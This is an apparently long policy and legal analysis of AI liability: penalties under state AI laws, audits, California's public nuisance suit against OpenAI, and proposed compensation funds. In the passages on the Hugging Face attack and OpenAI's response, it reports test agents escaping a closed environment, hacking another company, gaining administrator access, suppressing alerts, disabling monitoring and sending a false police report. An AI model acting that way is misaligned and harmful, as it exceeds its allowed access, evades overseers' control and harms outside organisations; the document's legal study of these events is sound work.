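A proposed New York bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and up to $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS.

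| Maximum penalty | Amount | Expected cost at one in five | Detection rate needed to deter a saving of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | Impossible |
| New York or Illinois, one later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | Impossible |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation lasting 100 days | $100 million | $20 million | Above 20% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation lasting 100 days | $300 million | $60 million | Above 6.7% |
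| EU, developer with revenue of €20 billion | €600 million | €120 million | Above 3.3% |

The last row assumes that skipping the precaution saves €20 million. All the rows assume the maximum penalty, which regulators may seldom seek. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate. If it imposed a fine of a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost would be €12 million, which is less than the saving.

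A daily penalty is useful because it grows the longer a breach stays hidden, but it works only if the breach counts as continuing. If a court treated a missed pre-release test as a violation that ended on the release date, the bill's higher figures would make little difference.

For a frontier developer, the largest cost of a precaution may be the profit lost to delay. Suppose a new model would earn $4 million a day in profit, and outside testing would delay its release by 60 days. Skipping the test would gain the developer $240 million. If regulators catch one breach in five, the penalty must exceed $1.2 billion, or $20 million for each day of delay avoided, to make skipping unprofitable. The maximum under RAISE Act 2.0 would be $60 million for a first violation lasting 60 days, and the EU maximum of €600 million would also be too small.

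These calculations leave out that a developer caught breaking its safety promises may also lose customers or staff and face closer attention from regulators. In the $20 million example, those consequences would have to cost the developer more than $99 million to make up for SB 53's low maximum. That is plausible for a very large company after a scandal, but much less so for a missing test that the public never hears about. SB 53's disclosure requirements may therefore deter more than its penalties do.

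### What inspections can achieve

If inspections raised the detection rate from one in five to one in two, the penalty needed in the $20 million example would fall from $100 million to $40 million.

The best evidence on inspections comes from workplace safety. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

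The agency chose at random whom to inspect, so the inspections probably caused the improvement. The study does not isolate the effect of fines, because inspectors also point out hazards and order employers to fix them, and some employers may not have noticed them before. The study therefore supports sending inspectors who can impose penalties, rather than penalties alone.

The state AI laws have no close equivalent to these inspections. New York has launched a programme in which independent researchers will test advanced models, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. The researchers could find a danger in a released model but could not visit a developer to check whether it ran the tests it promised. The Commission has more power because it can demand access to a model and evaluate it.

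Illinois relies on auditors. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report and a summary of its findings.

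An auditor that wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often falsely reported pollution just below the legal limit. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Illinois could copy this by having a state agency assign the auditors, although a judgement about a model's safety is harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney.

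RAISE Act 2.0 would require audits in New York too, by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A licence that the state can withdraw would give auditors a reason to be honest, even if developers still chose them.

Employees can also reveal breaches that outsiders would miss. California and Illinois protect staff who manage safety risks if they report dangers. California's legislators removed contractors from this protection, and New York dropped its original law's special protections for employees, according to Cooley. These changes make breaches harder to detect, so a larger penalty is needed to deter them.

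### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make a problem worse. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals rose to about twice their earlier level and stayed high after the centres removed the fine. Lateness barely changed in the other four centres, which had no fine.

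One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and came to see the fine as payment for extra childcare. Another is that they hadn't known what the centre would do if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was minor. Either would explain why removing the fine did not restore the old behaviour.

The second explanation applies more directly to AI companies. A developer that feared an unpredictable response to skipping a test might conclude from SB 53 that the most it would lose is $1 million. The first explanation may matter too, because employees who would object to breaking a safety promise could find it harder to argue against a decision that managers present as a small business expense.

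The study is weaker evidence against large fines than against small ones. The centres charged late parents about $3, and a fine of $100 might well have made them punctual. Embarrassment also affects companies less than it affects late parents, and companies have accountants who compare costs. Treating a fine as a price is harmful only if the fine is too low. In Shavell's model of liability, a charge equal to the harm works because firms treat it as a price. A $1 million penalty is far too low for skipping a test that would have prevented $50 million of expected harm.

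Legislators could also increase the consequences with each breach, which would make it harder to treat a penalty as a routine expense. New York and Illinois triple the maximum to $3 million for later violations, but that is still small for a company with revenue above $500 million, at less than 0.6% of its revenue.

### Rules that fall behind the technology

Critics of AI regulation often object that rules become outdated before regulators can change them. A law that required one biological weapons test could become useless if new models learned to recognise the test. A developer would still have to pay for the test, and might treat passing it as proof that the model was safe.

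The state laws partly avoid this by letting developers choose their own tests and requiring them to review their frameworks every year. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new statute. The same flexibility also lets a developer weaken its promises.

The laws' coverage is more likely to become outdated. All three depend on the 10²⁶ threshold, but better training methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing power. PYMNTS reports that RAISE Act 2.0 would also cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. This would extend coverage to expensive models below the threshold, but not to cheap ones.

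A developer must publish its report on a model by the time it releases the model, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and one of the models involved was not public. The frameworks that the states require must also cover risks from internal use, so a developer could violate its framework before releasing anything. RAISE Act 2.0 would also require quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out themselves.

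### Compliance on paper

A developer could obey most of these rules by producing documents, without making its models safer. It could publish a framework, report that it had followed the framework, and hire an auditor to confirm that the required sections existed. Illinois's audit checks compliance with the law, not whether the model is safe to release, so an auditor can truthfully report that a company ran the tests its framework promised even if those tests were weak.

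The laws also protect developers who make false statements in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This is fair to companies, because predictions about AI risk will often be wrong. But it makes cases harder for the state to win, because the state must show that the company had no reasonable basis for its statement. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, which would make it harder for managers to claim they did not know what was in them.

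Documents can still be useful. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published the framework and a report on the model, which let outsiders compare what the company promised with what it did. But publishing them helps only if someone reads them and a regulator can act on a clear breach.

The political support for the Illinois law is consistent with the view that it costs developers little. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill and that only five senators voted against it. But the companies may have backed it because they wanted similar rules across states, or because they thought an audit requirement would burden their less careful competitors more.

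### A federal duty of care

Congress could replace the states' approach with a more general standard. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which AI companies would have to show they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand this proof and send government auditors to test the companies' products.

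A duty of care would apply to developers A and B alike, so B could not defend a dangerous release by pointing out that it had promised nothing. Deciding what is reasonable is difficult, and Reuters could not determine how the senators would define it. Courts in negligence cases decide this after an accident, but the commerce secretary would have to decide it in advance, with little evidence about how often the precautions prevent disasters.

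The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four others in July, would have the government license independent organisations to assess developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains that the commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

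A suspension can deter more than a fine with a low maximum. For the developer earning $4 million a day from a new model, a 60-day suspension would cost $240 million, and nobody would have to calculate that figure in advance. It would also stop the dangerous activity, which a developer could continue after paying a fine. But under the Frontier Act, an imminent catastrophe triggers a suspension, so a company that skipped a test without obvious danger would not necessarily face one.

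Reuters reports that part of the Senate proposal would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. This is preemption, the doctrine that defeated New York's climate law, though here Congress would displace state law deliberately. Developers would have more reason to be careful if the proposal replaced a $1 million state penalty with a $100 million federal one, but they could have less to fear for several years if it banned state penalties before federal officials had defined reasonable care.

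New York and Illinois already have a way to reduce duplication with federal rules. New York's office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer can choose to follow that rule instead. Illinois allows the same for the whole of its law, if the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits. In both states, a developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it has violated state law, so the attorney general can still seek a penalty.

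As of September, the federal bills were unlikely to become law. Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

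## California's suit against OpenAI and the public nuisance cases behind it

State prosecutors can also sue an AI developer without relying on an AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. Officials first used the claim centuries ago against people who blocked highways or fouled rivers. More recently, governments have used it to make paint and drug companies pay billions of dollars.

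### What the state must prove

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that injures health, offends the senses or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state must show that the defendant created or helped create the hazard, and that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. The interference is unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

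The state doesn't have to name an injured person, because the right belongs to the public. Suppose a factory leaves leaking drums of solvent beside a reservoir that serves 200,000 people. The residents might all be unable to prove that the solvent made them ill, but the state can still sue because they all depend on the reservoir. In California, a private person can bring the claim only if the nuisance injures her in a way that it doesn't injure everyone else.

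The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing a continuing hazard. A court can order the defendant to do the work or to pay into an abatement fund, which does not compensate individuals. If removing the drums and cleaning the reservoir costs $3 million, the factory pays $3 million, even if the solvent has already done $40 million of harm. Anyone who wants compensation for that harm must sue for damages and prove causation in the usual way. A firm that expects only an abatement order therefore has too little reason to be careful when the clean-up would cost much less than the harm.

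### Lead paint in California

Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, and nine other Californian cities and counties later joined the case. Dust and chips from lead paint can damage young children's brains. The United States banned lead paint in homes in 1978, but it remained on the walls of older houses. Nobody could tell which company had made the paint in a particular house.

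In 2014, after a trial without a jury, a judge ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund. ConAgra, a food company, had inherited the liabilities of a paint maker. The judge found that the three companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it would harm children. The fund would pay to inspect houses and make the paint in them safe, but it would pay nothing to children who had been poisoned. Any money left after four years would go back to the companies.

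A California appeals court upheld the finding in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017). The governments had to show only that each company's promotion had been a substantial factor in putting lead paint into homes across the ten cities and counties, not which company's paint was in which house. The three companies were jointly liable, so the governments could collect the whole sum from any of them, as under CERCLA.

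But the court found no good evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950. It limited the fund to houses built before 1951, and in 2018 a judge recalculated the cost as $409 million. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, about 27% of the original order.

The companies objected that they had sold a lawful product and that landlords had let the paint decay. The first objection has some force, since the companies had to pay for advertising that was more than 60 years old. But the court held them liable for promoting a use they knew to be dangerous, not merely for selling paint, and they could have avoided promoting that use at the time.

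### What the opioid settlements require

Most states and thousands of local governments sued the makers and sellers of opioid painkillers, and public nuisance was often their main claim. They alleged that manufacturers had played down the risk of addiction, and that distributors and pharmacies had ignored signs that people were diverting the drugs. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest American distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion, with $21 billion coming from the distributors over 18 years. Settlements with other companies later took the total above $50 billion.

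The 1998 tobacco settlement let states spend the money as they liked. Under the 2021 opioid agreements, governments must spend at least 85% of the settlement money on the opioid crisis, for example on treatment or drugs that reverse an overdose. The agreements require public reports only on money spent on other things, which makes the rule difficult to check. They also don't stop a county from using the money to replace what it already spends on treatment.

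The companies and governments negotiated these sums, so no court tested whether they matched the cost of abatement. In the few California cases that reached a judgment, the result depended on how closely the defendant's conduct was linked to the hazard. In 2021 a state judge ruled for four manufacturers because several local governments had not shown that misleading marketing led doctors to write medically inappropriate prescriptions. In 2022 a federal judge found Walgreens liable for a public nuisance in San Francisco, where its pharmacists had filled suspicious prescriptions without checking them properly, and the company then settled for $230 million.

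### Rulings that nuisance law does not cover products

Courts in other states have refused to extend public nuisance this far. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million for the first year of the state's plan to reduce opioid addiction. He cut this to $465 million after realising he had counted a cost of about $107,000 as $107 million. The Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out the whole award in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021).

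The court held that Oklahoma's nuisance law covers crimes and conflicts over property, but not making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It reasoned that an injury from a product usually violates an individual's right rather than a public one. It added that a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it, and could face liability forever if nuisance law applied.

A company that cannot remove lead paint from a stranger's wall can still pay someone else to do it, so the argument about control is weaker than it looks. The worry about unlimited liability is more serious, because many lawful products contribute to social problems. If every seller of alcohol or fast food could owe the cost of treating those problems, judges would be making policy that legislatures normally make.

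The Ohio Supreme Court reached a similar result for a different reason. A federal judge had ordered CVS, Walgreens and Walmart to pay two Ohio counties $650.6 million over 15 years. In *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024), the court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products, even where a government asks only for abatement. The ruling depends on the wording of that statute, so it has less influence elsewhere than the Oklahoma decision.

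Neither decision binds a court in California. Both are also easier to distinguish in a case about a company's own operations. OpenAI was running the agents itself, and had not sold them, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental models that OpenAI was testing as agents in a supposedly closed environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

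The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the attack as part of a pattern. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

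### The two claims

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure testing, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. His second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing of its models is a public nuisance.

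According to the state, OpenAI failed to take several precautions:

- It left out or removed safeguards in experimental models that it builds into its public ones.
- It tested the models in an environment that agents could escape.
- It did not monitor the tests closely enough to notice the escape.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already got out.
- It did not follow its own internal policies.

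The first accusation is the hardest to sustain alone, because a developer testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may learn little from a version trained to refuse. But removing the safeguards makes the other precautions more important, just as a laboratory with good reason to work with a live virus needs sealed rooms and someone watching the doors.

A developer could reduce its exposure to the claim about misleading statements by promising less, as with SB 53. That would not help it against the nuisance claim, which depends on how dangerous the testing was.

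Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state says it therefore can't tell how many incidents there were. This could affect the size of the penalties and the design of any order to make testing safer.

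### How to count the violations

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and has kept the option of adding others. The two could therefore owe a combined $5,000 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. However, the Unfair Competition Law does not define a violation, so the total depends mostly on what the court counts as one.

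| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading promise | 1 million (assumed) | $5 billion |

Californian courts have accepted very large counts of violations when a company misled many people. In 2022, an appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a case about pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication, and the appeal court upheld the penalty for about 240,000 of them. The $2,500 per violation is a maximum, and judges must consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford.

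Counting by customer ties the penalty more to the number of people a company misled than to the danger it created. A developer that made one false promise to a million customers could owe billions even if its tests were fairly safe, while one that promised nothing and ran far more dangerous tests might owe a few million. The large figure is also speculative here, because the state would have to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading and persuade the court to count them by customer.

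None of the penalties would go to Hugging Face. When the attorney general wins penalties under this law, California divides the money between the state and the county where the court sits, and reserves it for enforcing consumer protection law.

The state also seeks restitution, which would return money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair practices, and disgorgement, which would take away its profits from those practices. Since 2024, California law has required disgorged profits in such cases to go to a state fund for victims of consumer fraud. The profits could far exceed the penalties but would be hard to calculate. The tests themselves earned nothing, so the state would have to show how much of the later revenue from OpenAI's models came from testing them unsafely or from misleading customers. If secure testing would have delayed a model by 30 days, and the model earned $4 million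 a day in profit, one plausible figure would be $120 million.

Florida had sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, also alleging public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's case concerns a chatbot that the public uses, so it is more vulnerable than California's to the argument that won in Oklahoma.

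### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, and that it would continue to work with the attorney general.

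His claim about the industry has some support. Four non-profits sued OpenAI and four of its competitors on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in that suit, says that several of the companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. It alleges, for example, that an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. News reports attributed the incident to an Anthropic model. Johnson notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

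Pointing out that other companies have the same failing is a weak defence, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their boats with working radios, although few tugboats had them at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a negligence case, but the same reasoning applies to whether testing without adequate monitoring is reasonable.

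OpenAI could also argue that nobody expected such an attack, which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview that CBS News quoted. But the state says OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The company did not need to foresee this particular attack to know that agents with hacking skills might escape and use them.

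Bonta's suit is the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Bonta discussed the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no ruling that day.

### Whether a court can abate a danger that has passed

The California court ordered companies to pay for making lead paint safe while it was still on the walls, but the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. If the attack were the whole nuisance, nothing would be left to abate, and Hugging Face could seek damages for its own losses. Hugging Face knows who attacked it and when, so it has none of the problems of proof that usually justify a fund.

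The state responds that the hazard is the way OpenAI tests its models, and that OpenAI still tests them that way. Courts can stop a nuisance before it does harm if the harm is likely enough. But California courts will not normally issue an injunction against a past wrong unless the defendant will probably repeat it, so the case may depend on whether OpenAI has fixed its testing.

OpenAI has some evidence that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the company calls the attack a "warning shot" and describes more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and more spending on intervening quickly when they misbehave. The state can point to OpenAI's later report, in early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according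 to the Associated Press. A month later, OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

I think the state has the stronger argument for now, because OpenAI reported a monitoring failure in October and so can't easily show that it solved the problem in the summer. The state's position will weaken if OpenAI goes a year without another serious escape before the trial. That would be good for the public, but it would also mean that a developer could avoid abatement by fixing its laboratory after the first disaster.

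### Whether risk alone interferes with a public right

The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. Most of these people have lost nothing. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of an escape in which agents break into 1,000 of 10 million computers and cause $50,000 of harm to each. The expected loss to each owner is 25 cents, so nobody would sue over it. Across all 10 million owners, the expected loss is $2.5 million.

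Courts have long treated some risks as public nuisances. A store of explosives in the middle of a city could be a nuisance before anything exploded, because it threatened everyone nearby. An AI agent that can break into computers threatens people much further away, who have just as little say in how the company stores it.

But a right that many people hold separately is not necessarily a public right. In *State v. Lead Industries Association* (2008), Rhode Island's highest court rejected a claim much like California's lead-paint case, partly because it saw a child's right not to be poisoned at home as an individual one. OpenAI could say the same about each owner's right to a secure computer. In *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court was also unwilling to recognise a public right to be free from the threat that others might misuse guns.

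California's courts have been more receptive to public nuisance claims. In the lead-paint case, the appeal court treated housing as an essential resource for the whole community. The internet fits that description at least as well, since hospitals and governments depend on it. OpenAI was also running the agents that created the danger, whereas the gun makers in Chicago's case had sold their products to others. The state's position therefore seems stronger than Chicago's, although no court has yet decided whether the risk of an AI system escaping can be a public nuisance.

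Even if it can, the state must show that the risk was unreasonable. It argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI will probably want the court to consider the value of testing as a whole, because testing helps developers find dangerous abilities before they release a model. The better comparison is between safe and unsafe testing. If spending $500,000 on a more secure environment would cut the chance of an escape from 5% to 1%, it would prevent $2 million of expected harm in the earlier example, so testing without it would be unreasonable, however useful the results.

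This makes the nuisance claim resemble negligence. Law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to rely on negligence. Another law professor, Anat Lior, said that a court can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Hundreds of agents attacking another company for two days without their developer noticing may also be evidence of fault, even if nobody can explain why each agent acted as it did.

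### What a court could order OpenAI to pay for

The most direct remedy would be an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI would pay for these changes, and the court would not have to estimate their cost. The paint companies paid into a fund because the hazard was in other people's houses, but OpenAI could make the changes itself because it controls its own laboratory.

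A fund would make more sense for any hazard that remains elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's agents had entered the systems of 1,000 organisations and might have left them open to further attacks. If checking and repairing each organisation's systems cost $30,000, the fund would need $30 million. The fund would not reimburse Hugging Face for the cost of responding to the July attack, because that would be damages for a past loss.

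The state could also ask for OpenAI to pay for better security at hospitals or public agencies. It argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments, and a court might accept this. But those organisations also need protection from human criminals and from other companies' agents, so it would be hard to say how much of the cost OpenAI should pay. The lead-paint decision gives the state only limited help, because the appeal court cut the fund when the evidence connected the companies to only some of the houses.

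A court also can't use an abatement fund to charge a developer for a disaster it narrowly avoided. If the July tests had carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm would have been $100 million. Punitive damages for near misses are meant to collect that amount. But if OpenAI had spent $20 million to make its testing safe before the judgment, and its agents had left no hazard behind, the court would have nothing to abate and OpenAI would pay nothing into the fund.

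The non-profits want a much more expensive remedy. Mint reports that they are asking a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced AI products. They do not seek penalties, which only public prosecutors can collect under the Unfair Competition Law. At an assumed profit of $4 million a day, a one-year ban on a new model would cost a developer about $1.5 billion. A judge would probably be more willing to require secure testing, which would address the hazard Bonta describes and let the company keep working.

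## Funds and industry pools proposed for frontier AI

A court can order a developer to pay into an abatement fund only while a hazard remains, but a legislature can decide before an accident who will pay for it. Several scholars have proposed ways to do this for AI, and some of their proposals borrow from the scheme Congress created in 1957 to share the cost of nuclear power accidents.

### The nuclear precedent

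Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because it accepted that companies would not build commercial reactors without a limit on their liability. The Act makes a reactor's owner responsible for all the damage an accident does to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether the owner or a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences.

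Private insurance pays for the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear reactor accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The owners of all large reactors share any excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so this can add $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the limit to $165.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion and is the most the industry can owe. Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

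Until a large accident happens, owners pay only for the private insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After such an accident, owners would pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

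The scheme's largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has done enough damage to require payments from other reactors' owners.

The cap leaves owners with little liability for the worst accidents. Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If one American reactor did $90 billion of damage, the industry would pay $16.3 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $73.7 billion. The reactor's owner would contribute $165.9 million, the same as the owner of a reactor that had no accident. A precaution that halved the damage to $45 billion would not reduce the owner's liability. The owner would still have other reasons to be careful,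 because it could lose its plant and its licence.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends capping AI developers' liability, together with strict liability and compulsory insurance. Bankruptcy already limits a company's liability, in effect, to what it owns. Suppose a developer has $5 billion, and the law caps its liability at $50 billion and makes it insure for that amount. Its premiums can then reflect ten times as much harm as it would otherwise have considered. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

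His argument depends on premiums that fall when a developer becomes safer. The nuclear industry's shared layer sets the same limit for every large reactor, so it lacks this feature, but it gives owners a reason to watch one another. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. When one utility's chief executive ignored the institute's warnings, it sent them to the utility's board and the NRC, which led to his removal. Shared payments can explain only part of this vigilance, because another serious accident could also turn the public against every plant, which would cost an owner far more than $166 million per reactor.

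### A fund for people who would lose in court

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes compensation funds modelled on the schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. Each sector, such as health or finance, would have its own fund, and AI companies would have to contribute in advance. The funds would pay people whose lawsuits would probably fail because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because the case would be too complex or expensive.

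If a bank's lending software unexpectedly discriminated against a woman and cost her $20,000, she would file a claim with the fund for financial services and would not have to prove that the developer should have foreseen the fault. She could refuse the fund's offer and sue, but accepting it would end her right to sue. Because victims keep this choice, the proposal is easier to defend against the objection from corrective justice than a fund that abolishes lawsuits.

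Riskier companies would pay more. Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest basing contributions on the awards that courts would probably have made. If claims on a sector's fund were expected to total $50 million and one developer's products accounted for 30% of them, that developer would pay $15 million. But the fund exists partly for harms that nobody could foresee, so its managers would have to price risks that the developer could not predict. Past claims would help them price common failures but not new ones.

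Such a fund also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If all developers paid a flat contribution, a careless one would pay no more than a careful one. Risk-based contributions reduce this problem only as far as the fund can measure each developer's risk.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi's 2020 proposal was not designed for catastrophes. They thought the chance of an AI crisis exhausting a fund was remote, so they saw little need for extra payments afterwards. If a fund held $2 billion and valid claims came to $60 billion, victims would receive about three cents on the dollar.

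### Frazier's AI superfund

A state could also seek money for its own costs. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier 2024) proposes adapting Vermont's climate law to charge developers after AI has contributed to expensive public problems. If AI made cyberattacks more common, for example, developers would pay part of what the state spent recovering from them. The state would not need to find each victim or show which model each attacker had used.

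Frazier thinks dividing the cost among companies may be easier than it seems because a few of them dominate the market. He points to how many advanced models each company has deployed and how many people use them, but gives no formula. He counts 45 models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, some with more than 100 million monthly users.

A developer's number of users is a poor measure of the risk it creates. Suppose a state spends $100 million recovering from AI-assisted attacks and bills developers in proportion to their users. Developer C has 10% of users, so it pays $10 million, but its weak safeguards caused $50 million of the damage. If C could prevent that damage by spending $8 million on better safeguards, its bill would fall by only $5 million, so it would leave them as they are. A developer with 60% of users would save $30 million if C fixed the problem, but it doesn't control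 C's model. Counting monthly users would also miss people who run a published model on their own computers.

Frazier would also charge large companies that adopt AI so quickly that they cause unemployment. The money would support and retrain the workers who lost their jobs. The charge could encourage companies to introduce AI more gradually, but it would be hard to apply fairly. A company that replaced 1,000 employees would owe money, while a new competitor that used AI from the start and took that company's customers might owe nothing.

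He admits that linking a meaningful share of cyberattacks to AI is "a big assumption", and that the scheme will work only if the state can divide the cost accurately. The state can easily add up its own recovery bills, but it can't tell from them how much lower the total would have been without AI.

### Making rivals pay when a developer cannot

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that surviving developers should cover catastrophic damages that a failed developer can't pay. The victims would first have to win their case against the developer that harmed them. The surviving developers would then share the unpaid damages in proportion to how risky each was.

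Suppose developer E causes $60 billion of damage and can pay $20 billion before it goes bankrupt. Four rivals share the remaining $40 billion. The table compares an equal division with one based on invented risk scores.

| Rival | Equal share | Risk score | Share by risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | 40 | $16 billion |
| B | $10 billion | 30 | $12 billion |
| C | $10 billion | 20 | $8 billion |
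| D | $10 billion | 10 | $4 billion |

The rivals have a reason to monitor E before the disaster. If E has a 1% chance each year of causing it, each rival's expected cost under equal shares is $100 million a year. Suppose sending experts to check E's safeguards would cost $70 million a year and halve the risk. Each rival's expected cost would fall by $50 million, so none would pay for the checks alone, although the four together would save $200 million. If they split the cost, each would pay $17.5 million a year to save $50 million.

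With risk scores, the checks would save A $80 million a year, B $60 million, C $40 million and D $20 million. A would therefore pay for them even if nobody else contributed. This partly solves the free-riding problem, but the rival with the strongest reason to monitor E is then the one with the highest risk score, which may be the worst judge of safety.

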